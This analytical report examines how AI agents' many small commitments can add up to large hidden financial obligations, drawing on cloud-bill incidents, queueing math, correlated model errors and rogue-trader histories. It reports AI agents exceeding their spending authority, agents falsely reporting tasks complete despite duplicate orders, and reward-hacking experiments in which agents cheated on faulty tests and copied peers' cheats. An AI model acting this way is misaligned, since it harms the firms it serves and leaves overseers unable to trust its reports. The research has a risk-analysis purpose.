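In the second case, a hobbyist used an AI agent to scan DN42, a network that enthusiasts run for fun. The network engineer Lan Tian (2026) described the incident in May 2026 in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. According to InfoQ (2026), the operator had given the agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline for the scan. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that a rented server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The agent chose five powerful servers, partly to have spare capacity. When it ran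 into errors during setup, it started over, each time adding duplicate servers and other equipment to the bill.

People on DN42 noticed the traffic and tried to confuse the agent, but it kept going. The operator shut it down after about a day, when the bill had reached $6,531.30, and asked the DN42 community for donations. Cross reports that Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. The reduced figure may be unreliable, because Cross also mistakes Lan Tian for the operator.

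In both cases the principal had given the agent access to a paid service, and the cloud provider had no obvious reason to doubt the agent's requests. Under the agency rules described earlier, the principal would probably have to pay. If Amazon did reduce the hobbyist's bill, this was easier because the hobbyist owed the whole amount to one company and could settle it in a single negotiation.

Billing alerts can also arrive too late to limit the spending. InfoQ reports that cloud billing alerts run about a day behind actual spending, which is roughly how long the hobbyist's whole incident lasted. The accounting agent did its damage in under an hour, so an alert the next day would have arrived after the company already owed the money.

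### What the known cases leave out

In both cases of runaway bills, nobody had set an effective limit on total spending. Each case involved one supplier, which already had an account for the customer and recorded every charge on a single bill, so the obligations were not hidden among many counterparties. Someone noticed the problem within about a day.

Cases like these are also the most likely to become known. Cloud providers record charges automatically and bill for them soon afterwards, and a bill of thousands of dollars for a small job makes a good story. An indemnity or an exclusivity promise might not cause trouble for years, and a firm that discovered one would have little reason to publicize it. The lack of reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that no such obligations exist, though it doesn't suggest that they do.

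The onion contract came closest to an obligation that the usual checks would miss, because it required no payment at first and the amount the shop owed would have depended on a future price. But it was with a single customer, the shop would probably have owed at most a few hundred dollars, and the agents canceled it before it took effect.

Most businesses that used AI agents had at least one incident in the previous year, according to an April 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, cited by Cross. More than a third had incidents that caused a direct financial loss. The figures Cross gives don't separate unwanted commitments from other causes of loss, such as security breaches or faulty software, and they don't include the size of the losses.

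Some firms already use agents in ways that could produce the missing kind of case. Liang and Xu note that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. They add that commercial purchasing systems have protections that the experiment deliberately left out, such as approval rules, databases for checking costs, and human sign-off. There may be nothing to report because those protections work. But if they check each contract and not the total, a problem might not show until many of the obligations fell due.

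## How do many small commitments add up to a large obligation?

A limit on the size of each order caps the total only if there is also a limit on the number of orders. In Mohammadi's example, fifty purchasing agents could commit their firm to $2.5 million, ten times its daily tolerance, if each placed one order of the maximum size. The total would be higher if any of them placed a second order.

In the simulated version, a typical order was about $15,000, and the firm later recovered an average of 75% of an order's value. The exposure that remained averaged $600,000, or 2.4 times the firm's $250,000 tolerance, which implies about $2.4 million of orders. Mohammadi also varied the number of agents while keeping the tolerance fixed. Ten agents stayed within the tolerance, 200 reached 9.7 times the tolerance, and 1,000 reached 48 times. This is about $12,000 of unrecoverable exposure per agent,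 so the firm would pass its tolerance at about 21 agents.

The overshoot grew with the fleet only because the tolerance stayed fixed. If a firm doubled its tolerance whenever it doubled its number of agents, the ratio would stay the same. But a firm might well add agents one at a time, give each new one the limit that worked for the last, and never compare the number of agents with the tolerance.

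A single agent can cause the same problem if it acts often enough. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) makes this point about customer-facing agents, which could take many actions that each stay under a limit. A refund agent with a $50 limit, for example, could still give away $100,000 in 2,000 refunds.

### The stock of open commitments

Commitments made on different days also add up, because each one stays open until the firm has paid or performed, or until the commitment lapses. A simple formula gives the average number open at any time:

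**stock of open commitments = new commitments per day × average days each stays open**

This is Little's law, a result from the study of queues. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof. A commitment that stays open for 90 days appears in 90 daily counts, so the daily counts over a period add up to the total number of days that commitments spent open. Dividing that total by the number of days in the period gives the average stock, and dividing it by the number of commitments gives the average time open.

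Suppose a firm has 200 agents that each make five $400 commitments a day, and each commitment stays open for 90 days. The firm will have 200 × 5 × 90 = 90,000 open commitments, with a gross exposure of $36 million. The inputs are invented but not extravagant, since each agent commits only $2,000 a day.

A manager who reads a daily report of new commitments would see $400,000 every day, but over the first 90 days the total value of open commitments would rise from $400,000 to $36 million. It would then level off, because as many commitments would close each day as opened.

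The formula holds even if commitments arrive unevenly, but it gives an average, so the stock on a busy day could be much higher. Little also stresses that the formula describes a past period, so to forecast its stock, a firm has to predict how many commitments its agents will make and how long they will last.

Multiplying 90,000 commitments by $400 also assumes that expensive commitments don't stay open longer than cheap ones. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* describes a more general version of the law that can weight each item, for instance by its cost. Suppose that 900 of the firm's 1,000 daily commitments are worth $100 and close after 10 days, while the other 100 are worth $3,100 and stay open for 810 days. The averages are still $400 and 90 days, but open commitments would eventually total about $252 million, seven times the earlier figure. Large contracts probably run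 longer than small purchases, so a firm that works from averages is likely to underestimate its total.

### Longer terms and automatic renewal

A longer contract term can increase what a firm owes without changing its current bills. Suppose a firm's agents sign ten software contracts a month, each costing $100 a month. After a year, the firm has 120 contracts and pays $12,000 a month, whether the contracts run for 12 months or 24. But it owes about $72,000 in future payments if they run for 12 months and about $216,000 if they run for 24. The monthly bills start to differ only in the second year, when the shorter contracts begin to expire. An agent told to get the lowest monthly price would have reason to choose the longer term if the supplier discounted it.

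A commitment that renews automatically has no fixed end. If one in ten of the 1,000 daily commitments renewed until canceled, and nobody canceled them, the number of renewing commitments would grow by 36,500 every year without leveling off.

A spending limit can renew automatically too. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the AI agent of Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing-software company Maxio, spent $1,000 in one weekend on tokens, the units of text for which AI providers charge. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) reports that the agent's wallet charged Jenkins's card another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out. The $1,000 therefore limited only each refill, and the agent could have kept spending for as long as the card worked.

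### Agents that delegate to other agents

An agent with $500 left to spend might divide a task among four sub-agents and tell each of them that it may spend up to $500. If they all obey, they can still spend $2,000 in total. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) warns that a rule against giving any sub-agent more than its parent has left does not prevent this. The parent has to divide the budget among the sub-agents.

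Some systems for delegating authority rely on other software to track total spending. *AIP* (2026), a proposed protocol for verifying what one agent has authorized another to do, lets an agent attach a budget to the authority it passes on. That budget is a ceiling for one authorization. The protocol does not keep a running total of what the recipient spends, so the software that runs the agents has to.

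Programming errors can have the same effect even if the agents share one budget. Two agents may check it at the same moment, both see $100 left, and each spend $80. Khan (2026) reproduced this kind of error in *Token Budgets*, and the agents exceeded their cap in all 30 runs. They never exceeded it when the program properly locked the budget during each check.

Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets, from the public records of 21 software projects. The largest loss was about $2,150. In a wider set of 110 entries, which also includes missing features and requests for budget controls, 27 mainly concerned repeated retries and 11 concerned delegation. Khan chose projects partly for their budget problems, so the collection shows that these faults recur but not how common they are. The losses were mostly charges for using AI models, which appear on a provider's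 bill fairly soon. An agent that delegated the power to sign contracts could make the same mistake with obligations that take much longer to discover.

### Duplicate orders

Suppose an agent places an order and the connection fails before a confirmation arrives. The supplier may already have the order, so if the agent tries again, the firm may end up with two orders.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how nine models handle this kind of failure, using simulated services for tasks such as billing customers and sending emails. When the action had gone through and only the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of cases, because they usually checked before trying again. When the original request was still on its way, they produced duplicates in 56% of cases, because they checked, found nothing, and tried again before the first request went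 through. When the network delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of cases, and the agents had no error message to alert them.

These rates apply only after a failure that Li introduced deliberately. If one in every 1,000 of the firm's commitments were delayed like this, and 56% of those led to a duplicate, the firm would have about 50 duplicates open at a time, worth $20,000, which is small next to $36 million. The larger concern is that the firm's records would be wrong. In 90% of the cases with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task, so a firm that relied on its agents' reports would count one order where the supplier had two.

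Suppliers can prevent most duplicates by accepting a unique reference number for each order, known as an idempotency key, and ignoring any repeat with the same number. In Li's experiment, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every service accepted keys. Keys work only if the agent reuses the original one when it retries an order. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key along with an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time.

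A lost confirmation can also cause agents to exceed a budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a coordinating agent has authority for two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment too, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and takes back its share of the budget. B spends that share on another payment, and then A's original payment goes through. The principal has now made three payments after authorizing only two, even though the coordinator divided the budget correctly at the start.

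### Obligations without a price

The $36 million also leaves out any promise that has no amount attached. A price guarantee or an indemnity might enter the firm's records at zero, or not at all. If 1% of the 90,000 open commitments include an indemnity of up to $50,000, the firm could owe up to $45 million on those 900 promises, more than the $36 million face value of the commitments it has counted. It would almost certainly owe far less, since most indemnities never lead to a claim. If one in 100 led to a full claim, the cost would be $450,000. But the firm cannot make even this rough estimate unless it knows how many indemnities its agents have given. Some indemnities have no upper limit, so the firm could not calculate a maximum for them.

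### When gross and net exposure mislead

Gross exposure usually overstates what a firm is likely to lose, because the firm may be able to cancel orders, resell goods or use one deal to cover another. The table divides the $36 million into four parts to show how much these options could reduce the loss. All the figures are invented.

| Commitments | Gross exposure | Loss in normal conditions | Loss in bad conditions |
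|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the firm can cancel for free | $12 million | $0 | $0 |
| Unneeded goods the firm can resell | $8 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| $6 million of purchases and $6 million of matching sales | $12 million | $0 | $4.5 million |
| Unneeded services the firm must pay for | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| **Total** | **$36 million** | **$6 million** | **$14.5 million** |

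In normal conditions, unwanted goods resell for 75% of their cost, and the customers in the matching sales pay as agreed. The firm then loses a sixth of its $36 million gross exposure. A manager who treated all of it as a likely loss might stop agents from making deals that carry little risk.

In bad conditions, those customers all fail to pay before delivery, and goods resell for only 25% of their cost. The firm still has to buy the $6 million of goods it meant to sell them, and it loses $4.5 million when it resells those goods. Its total loss is more than twice what it expected, although its agents have made no new commitments.

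A firm could recover less from each order just when it needs the money most, for example if its agents all try to resell the same product at once. Mohammadi simulated a shared trigger that cut average recovery from 75% to 25%, which tripled the average loss on each order. Even with a shared ledger that limited its total exposure, the fleet exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs, because the ledger's limit was still based on normal recovery.

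Free cancellation is also less certain than the table suggests, because the right to cancel may end when the supplier ships the goods. If the firm discovered the build-up only after its suppliers had shipped the first $12 million of orders, it would have to resell those goods too. Reselling them at 25% of their cost would add $9 million to the loss.

Offsetting deals are safest when they are with the same company. If a firm owes a trading partner $100,000, the partner owes it $90,000, and their contract lets them settle the difference, the firm owes only $10,000 even if the partner goes bankrupt. Deals with two different companies, like the timber purchase and sale described earlier, don't give the firm this protection. Agents that search widely for the best price will often buy from one company and sell to another, so a firm that uses them may have many offsetting deals that lack this protection.

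## Why might many agents' obligations fall due at the same time?

A firm can carry many open commitments if only a few cost it money at any one time. Suppose the 90,000 open commitments of $400 each are now contingent obligations, such as refund promises, which the firm pays only when a customer makes a claim. If each promise has a 1% chance of being claimed, the firm should expect 900 claims, costing $360,000. The expected cost is the same whether or not the claims are linked, but links make the actual cost much harder to predict.

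The variance of the number of calls, a measure of how widely it can spread around the average, is:

**variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]**

Here N is the number of commitments, p is the chance of a call on each, and r is the correlation between calls on any two commitments. r is 0 if a call on one doesn't change the chance of a call on the other, and 1 if the two calls always come together. A small r matters because 90,000 commitments form about four billion pairs, and each pair adds a little to the variance.

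The standard deviation of the cost, roughly how far the actual cost tends to be from the average, is $400 times the square root of the variance. If the calls are independent, it is about $12,000, so a firm that set aside $400,000 would almost never run short. If r is 0.05, it is about $800,000, more than twice the expected cost.

Several patterns could produce a correlation of 0.05. In one, customers call on about 0.8% of the promises in 99 quarters out of 100, which costs the firm about $280,000 each time. In the other quarter, a shared cause leads them to call on about 23%, and the firm owes $8.3 million. The average is still $360,000 per quarter. A firm could have only ordinary quarters for ten years and conclude that its promises cost slightly less than expected.

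Insurers rely on large numbers of policies to make their total costs predictable. The table shows why this works only when claims are independent.

| Open commitments | Expected cost | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | $3,600 | $1,200 | $8,100 |
| 9,000 | $36,000 | $3,800 | $80,000 |
| 90,000 | $360,000 | $12,000 | $800,000 |
| 900,000 | $3.6 million | $38,000 | $8 million |

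If calls on the commitments are independent, the standard deviation of the total cost falls from a third of the expected cost to about 1% of it as the number of commitments grows. If the calls have a correlation of 0.05, it stays at about 2.2 times the expected cost. Splitting the same $36 million into smaller promises would still leave the standard deviation close to $800,000. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) uses the same correction to calculate how many independent forecasters a group of similar forecasters is equivalent to. By that measure, the firm's 90,000 promises spread its risk no better than 20 independent promises of $1.8 million each.

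The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. The real figure would depend on what the agents promised, what could trigger those promises, and how similarly the agents behave.

### One event that triggers many promises

The simplest cause of correlation is that many promises depend on the same event, which can happen with or without AI. The retailer that guaranteed the price of 10,000 heaters would owe a refund on all of them after a single price cut, so the correlation among those promises is 1. It would be much lower if the retailer had guaranteed the prices of 10,000 unrelated products.

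Agents can add to this by responding to the same event in the same way. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which an asset's true value changed twice and agents traded it alongside traders who bought and sold at random. In runs where the agents received only neutral commentary, every order they placed pushed the price toward the true value. This made the market more accurate, especially when agents were a larger share of the traders. But if a firm's fifty purchasing agents all see the same price alert, the same good judgment could lead them to place fifty orders at once.

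### Similar models make similar mistakes

If a firm's agents all misread the same clause, every contract that contains it could cause trouble when suppliers start to enforce it. Independent misreadings would instead produce a small, steady number of bad contracts.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A firm that buys two good models from two vendors may therefore get less variety than it expects.

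Kim and colleagues also ran a test closer to a business decision, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation may come from the human ratings used as the correct answers, since one unusually harsh rating would make every model look too generous. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with less than 1% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit. But agents that screen suppliers do similar work, and if many of them favored the same supplier, its failure would disrupt many contracts at once.

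Agents need to forecast to price contingent commitments such as guarantees. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Surprising events account for some of the correlation, because they make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from separate research, so the comparison is rough.

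In the other study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A firm that has a second model check its agents' contracts could therefore miss many of the mistakes. Project Vend's AI supervisor, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, had a similar weakness.

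Copies of a single model are even more alike. Begin and colleagues had small open models answer quiz questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies to hardly more. The correlation rose when developers trained a model to give answers people prefer, from 0.47 to 0.75 in the largest model tested. The questions were about popular misconceptions, which may have made the models look more alike than they would in other work.

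Telling copies of a model to behave differently does not fully solve the problem. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to name things such as a city or a letter, and rewarded them for choosing something different from a copy of themselves. The copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for pairs of humans. Purchasing agents told to spread their orders across suppliers might have the same difficulty if they could not see each other's choices.

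These correlations cannot replace r in the formula, because they describe how often models make the same mistake, whereas r describes how often two obligations fall due together. A thousand contracts with the same misread indemnity cost nothing until something triggers the indemnities, and the triggers may be unrelated. Shared mistakes make it more likely that a single event will affect many contracts, but these experiments do not show how much more likely.

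### Updates, instructions and shared information

A vendor's update can change the behavior of every agent on a model at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by Federal Reserve system economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026), recommends that firms retest their agents after any change of model, prompt or tool. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), adds that a firm may not know about risks its suppliers introduce, because developers keep information confidential or have not noticed the risks themselves. Both works rely on reasoning here and do not measure the effect of an update. If an update made the firm's 200 agents misread renewal clauses, and nobody noticed for a week, they would make 7,000 commitments worth $2.8 million in that time. Commitments made before the update would be unaffected.

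Experimental evidence suggests that one shared instruction can affect many agents' behavior. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A firm that tells its purchasing agents that "orders under $10,000 are approved automatically" might similarly encourage them to split orders, though the study did not test this.

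Shared information can mislead many agents in the same way. Ross and colleagues gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the asset's displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When agents made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment tested shared instructions as well as shared data. In a milder test, *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that adding an analyst's stock rating to the prompt made nearly all models agree with analysts more, and many agreed over 90% of the time. These findings apply fairly directly to purchasing agents that all read the same price forecast or supplier rating, but a firm whose agents draw on separate sources would be less exposed.

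### Agents that copy one another

Agents can also influence each other without any outside event. In Vaid's team experiments, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Rejecting the cheat offered limited protection. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

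Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of those with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

Something similar could happen if a purchasing agent got a $15,000 order past a $10,000 threshold by splitting it in two, and other agents saw the approved orders in a shared log. If they copied the trick, each order would still look normal while the firm's total exposure grew.

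Agents will probably copy each other less in commerce than they did in Vaid's experiments. All the tasks there were programming problems, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and honest work could not pass the test. Purchasing agents can usually do their job without breaking a rule, and many never see each other's orders. The cheating also did not always last, as none of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Behavior also depended on the model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

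Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that agents could move together even if they all ran on different models, provided they followed each other more closely under stress. They acknowledge that no experiment has tested whether agents do this. They also cite a 2025 study by Hansen and Lee that used language models to repeat a classic experiment on financial herding. The models relied on their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for human professionals. Instructions to maximize profit made the models somewhat more willing to follow others when doing so was profitable.

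### Can monitoring remove the risk?

Nagaraj and Lee's larger argument begins with a formula modeled on the one banks use for expected losses on loans:

**expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × reach**

The probability rises with the number of steps an agent takes between reviews. Severity is the damage left after the firm has detected and repaired what it can, and reach is how much the action can affect. If one cause makes all three worse at once, multiplying their averages underestimates the expected loss. In one simulation, that method gave $838, but the true average was $1,775. Correlation can therefore raise the expected loss as well as the spread around it. The refund example left this out by fixing the chance and cost of each call.

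They then consider a fleet of agents built on one model. In their example, a shared failure has a 3% chance of occurring and causes 1 unit of harm per agent, while unrelated problems add an average of 0.15 units per agent. The expected harm is 0.18 units per agent. In the worst 5% of cases, however, harm in a very large fleet averages about 0.75 units per agent, because the shared failure occurs in three-fifths of those cases. Adding more agents does not lower this figure, though it would fall toward 0.15 as the fleet grew if there were no shared failure.

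Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention, not monitoring, can remove the risk of irreversible harm. In their example, each session of an agent's work has a 0.59% chance of an irreversible loss of at least $50,000. The average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is then at least about $29,700, far above the example's tolerance of $2,500. No amount of review changes this, but only because the proof assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible act. An earlier simulation in the same work lets review block some of these acts.

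The paper's result weakens if review can intercept the act. If review stopped 95% of these losses, the $29,700 minimum would fall to about $1,500. But the simulated figure was higher, at about $148,000, because most of the losses were larger than $50,000. Review would therefore have to stop about 98% of them to meet the tolerance. All these numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real deployments.

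The assumption often fails for commercial commitments, because a firm can hold an order or contract until someone approves it, and many already do. Nagaraj and Lee would count a separate approval that the agent cannot bypass as prevention, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. Their claim applies better to checks that happen after signing, because a firm that finds 900 unlimited indemnities at that point cannot cancel them unless the counterparties agree.

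Even late monitoring can limit a build-up of small commitments by stopping agents from making more. An alert that shut down the runaway accounting agent after five minutes would have prevented most of its $50,000 cloud bill, even if the firm had to pay for the first few thousand requests.

### Why agents on one model may behave differently

Agents that share a model may still have different instructions, budgets and users. One may buy office chairs while another negotiates software licenses. In Begin and colleagues' experiment, giving ten copies of a model distinct roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, cut the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44. Ballestero and colleagues found that agents matched less often when they had different personas or ran on different models. They also cite a 2025 bargaining study by Imas and colleagues, which found no evidence that negotiations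 conducted through AI were more alike than those between humans.

Similarity can also be useful. If a model reliably notices unlimited indemnities, every agent built on it can refuse them.

But moderate differences between agents may not be enough. Even if r were only 0.01, the standard deviation of the firm's refund costs would be about $360,000, thirty times the figure for independent calls. Varying the commitments could help more. Suppose the 90,000 promises were split evenly among 100 kinds, with a correlation of 0.05 within each kind and none between kinds. The standard deviation would fall from $800,000 to about $81,000, even if every agent ran on the same model. A firm whose agents all sell the same product with the same guarantee would not get this benefit, however much it varied their instructions.

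## How did rogue traders and delegated underwriters build up obligations unseen?

Banks have long employed traders who can commit them to large sums in seconds, and they use two basic controls to check them. The first, separation of duties, means that the person who makes a deal does not also record it or pay for it. Traders work in the front office, while a separate back office settles their trades by exchanging the money and securities. Many banks also have a middle office that checks positions and profits. The second, trade confirmation, means asking the counterparty whether a deal exists and on what terms. A trader may be able to enter a false deal in the bank's own records, but getting another company to confirm it is much harder.

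Barings, Société Générale and UBS each suffered a huge loss after one trader got around these controls. In all three cases, other people saw warning signs long before anyone understood what had happened.

### Barings and account 88888

Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures subsidiary of Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Barings had authorized him to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying on one and selling on the other. This seemed to carry little risk, because each purchase had a matching sale. But he also bet on the direction of Japanese shares and bonds, and sold options that could have cost the bank an unlimited amount. He hid his losses in account 88888. According to Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson*, which draws on a Singapore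 inquiry, he opened the account on July 3, 1992, soon after the subsidiary joined the Singapore exchange as a clearing member.

Kenneth Clarke, the British finance minister, summarized the official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), for Parliament (Hansard, 1995). Barings' losses exceeded £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. After the bank collapsed on February 26, 1995, they stood at £827 million. Closing out the positions brought the total to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Barings had recorded capital of only about £350 million, but it might have survived if it had found the loss at the end of 1994.

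In Singapore, Leeson managed the back office as well as the trading, so he controlled the records of his own deals. Barings' internal auditors warned about this in August 1994 and recommended that he give up the back office, but he kept it. The subsidiary's outside auditor nevertheless described its controls as satisfactory.

Leeson could hide losses from London, but he still had to pay the exchange. When a futures position loses money, the exchange issues a margin call, a demand for cash to cover the loss. Leeson met these calls largely with money from London. Singapore exchange officials told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that London sent $921 million between the start of January and February 24, 1995. If his purchases and sales had really matched, gains on one exchange would have offset most of the losses on the other.

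Managers in London sent the money without checking Leeson's requests against any known trades. They generally seem to have believed that Barings was lending it to clients, but the bank's credit committee never reviewed the loans. Managers also didn't ask why Barings had apparently lent over £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral. They could have found out more, because the group's securities company received daily details of the margin calls on all Barings' Singapore trades, according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*.

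The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers* recounts how a Singapore exchange official wrote to a Barings executive about a margin shortfall in account 88888, which the official identified by number. The official complained that nobody at the subsidiary seemed to know anything about it when Leeson was away. Barings officials assured the exchange that they had enough credit to meet the bank's obligations, but this did not explain what the obligations were for.

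Leeson's authorized business also helped hide his unauthorized trading. It involved very large positions that were riskless in theory, so large trading volumes and margin payments did not surprise his managers. It also appeared to be very profitable, at one point producing over 60% of the revenue from Barings' derivatives business worldwide. According to Clarke, no one at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities at any time in 1994.

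No internal control exposed the position. Markets turned against Leeson in the last two weeks of February, and the bank discovered the losses soon after he disappeared. A quarter of the eventual gross losses came on a single day. According to The Independent, the Singapore inspectors concluded that Barings could probably have avoided collapse by acting before February, when it had lost only a quarter of the final amount.

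### Société Générale and the fictitious trades

Jérôme Kerviel worked on a Société Générale desk that sold turbo warrants, which let customers bet on shares or indexes with borrowed money. He was supposed to hedge them by taking opposite positions, so that the bank would gain or lose little when the market moved. The desk's net risk limit was €125 million. In January 2008, Kerviel built up an unauthorized position of €49 billion in 13 working days, according to Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), an internal inquiry. The bank had an interest in blaming one employee, but its inspectors also criticized his managers at length.

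The limit failed to stop Kerviel because it applied to net exposure. If he bought €1 billion of index futures and recorded a fictitious sale for the same amount, the bank's systems would show a net exposure of zero, although gross exposure would be €2 billion. His manager checked that the desk's net position was within its limit, but the operations division had no check on positions with a large face value. The inspectors found 947 fictitious trades that hid risk in this way.

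Kerviel also had to hide his profits. On March 1, 2007, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in the company SolarWorld at €63 each and a sale of the same number at €53. This left him with no shares and a fictitious loss of €22.7 million, which he could use to offset real profits.

Trade confirmation should have caught the fictitious trades, since no counterparty would have recognized them. Kerviel therefore chose kinds of trades that the bank would not confirm right away. Some had start dates well in the future, and by market custom banks confirmed these only a few days before they started. Others were with a subsidiary, ClickOptions, whose records the bank compared with its own once a month. For many trades, he entered a placeholder such as "pending" instead of a real counterparty. He canceled the trades before anyone checked them and entered new ones.

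Separation of duties did not stop him either. A middle-office assistant, who reported to a different division, entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The inspectors found signs that the assistant knew about the fraud, but they could not question him and left the matter to the courts.

Other employees did notice anomalies. The inspectors counted 74 alerts about Kerviel's trading, 39 of them directly linked to the fraud. The table gives four examples of the warnings the bank received.

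| Date | Warning | Who saw it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | A €95 million gap between trading records and the accounts | Middle-office staff and accountants | Staff did not verify Kerviel's explanation, and managers who heard about the problem did not react |
| June 2007 | Gaps of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank's records and its subsidiary's | Accountants | Operations staff blamed a wrongly entered counterparty, and the accountants did not tell their superiors |
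| October 2007 | A €10 million breach of the desk's risk limit | Kerviel's manager and the manager above him | Kerviel confirmed the breach, and his manager did not investigate the cause |
| November 2007 | A letter from the Eurex exchange that mentioned a purchase of 6,000 index futures in two hours | Compliance staff and Kerviel's manager | Compliance passed on Kerviel's explanation, which did not fully answer the exchange's questions |

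The staff usually followed their procedures, which required them to resolve the discrepancy. They asked Kerviel about it, and he gave an explanation or corrected the trade. The procedures did not explicitly require them to check whether his explanation was true or to report large amounts to their superiors, and the staff rarely did either. Kerviel also varied his methods to avoid dealing with the same people as often. Someone who had seen all the alerts together would have had much more reason to doubt him.

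His profits were suspicious too. In 2007, he reported €25 million from trading on the bank's own account, but the inspectors calculated that his legitimate trading could explain only about €3 million.

The bank also had accurate information about Kerviel's real positions. Futures exchanges require a deposit for each contract, and the broker Fimat sent Société Générale a daily statement of the deposits due on each account. One account belonged exclusively to Kerviel's trading unit. From April 2007, his trading accounted for about a quarter of the deposits his division owed to Fimat's Frankfurt office, and for up to 60% in early November. The employees who received the statements were responsible for covering the total, so they never analyzed the individual accounts and did not know which unit this one belonged to. A monthly breakdown of the related costs went to an executive five levels above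 Kerviel, but not to his immediate managers.

Kerviel was caught after he made a mistake in early January 2008, when he changed the counterparty on eight fictitious trades from the subsidiary to an outside broker. The risk department noticed an unusually large exposure to that broker. One employee asked him about it and later admitted that she had not understood his answer, but the department considered the problem solved once he canceled the trades.

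Accountants calculating how much capital the bank needed had already received data that included the eight trades. They began asking questions on January 15 and were not satisfied to hear that Kerviel had canceled them. He then claimed that the true counterparty was a different company and produced a forged email to support this. On Saturday, January 19, the bank contacted that company and learned that the trades were fictitious. It found the full position the next day and sold it over the following three days, losing €6.4 billion. His 2007 profit of €1.5 billion reduced the overall loss to €4.9 billion.

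Kerviel had made that profit by twice building up positions of around €30 billion in 2007 and closing them before anyone noticed. If he had stopped at the end of that year, the bank might never have found out. People have less reason to investigate a position that makes money, so known cases probably understate how often controls miss large positions.

### UBS and the trades with no other side

In response to Société Générale's loss, UBS reviewed its own defenses in 2008 and found no weakness that a rogue trader could systematically exploit over a long period, according to the *Final Notice* (2012) from the FSA, Britain's financial regulator at the time. The review did suggest a closer look at the bank's business in exchange-traded funds (ETFs). In 2010, UBS decided that this was unnecessary because a recent audit had covered the ETF desk. Kweku Adoboli traded on that desk in London, and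 investigators later found unauthorized trading going back to December 2008.

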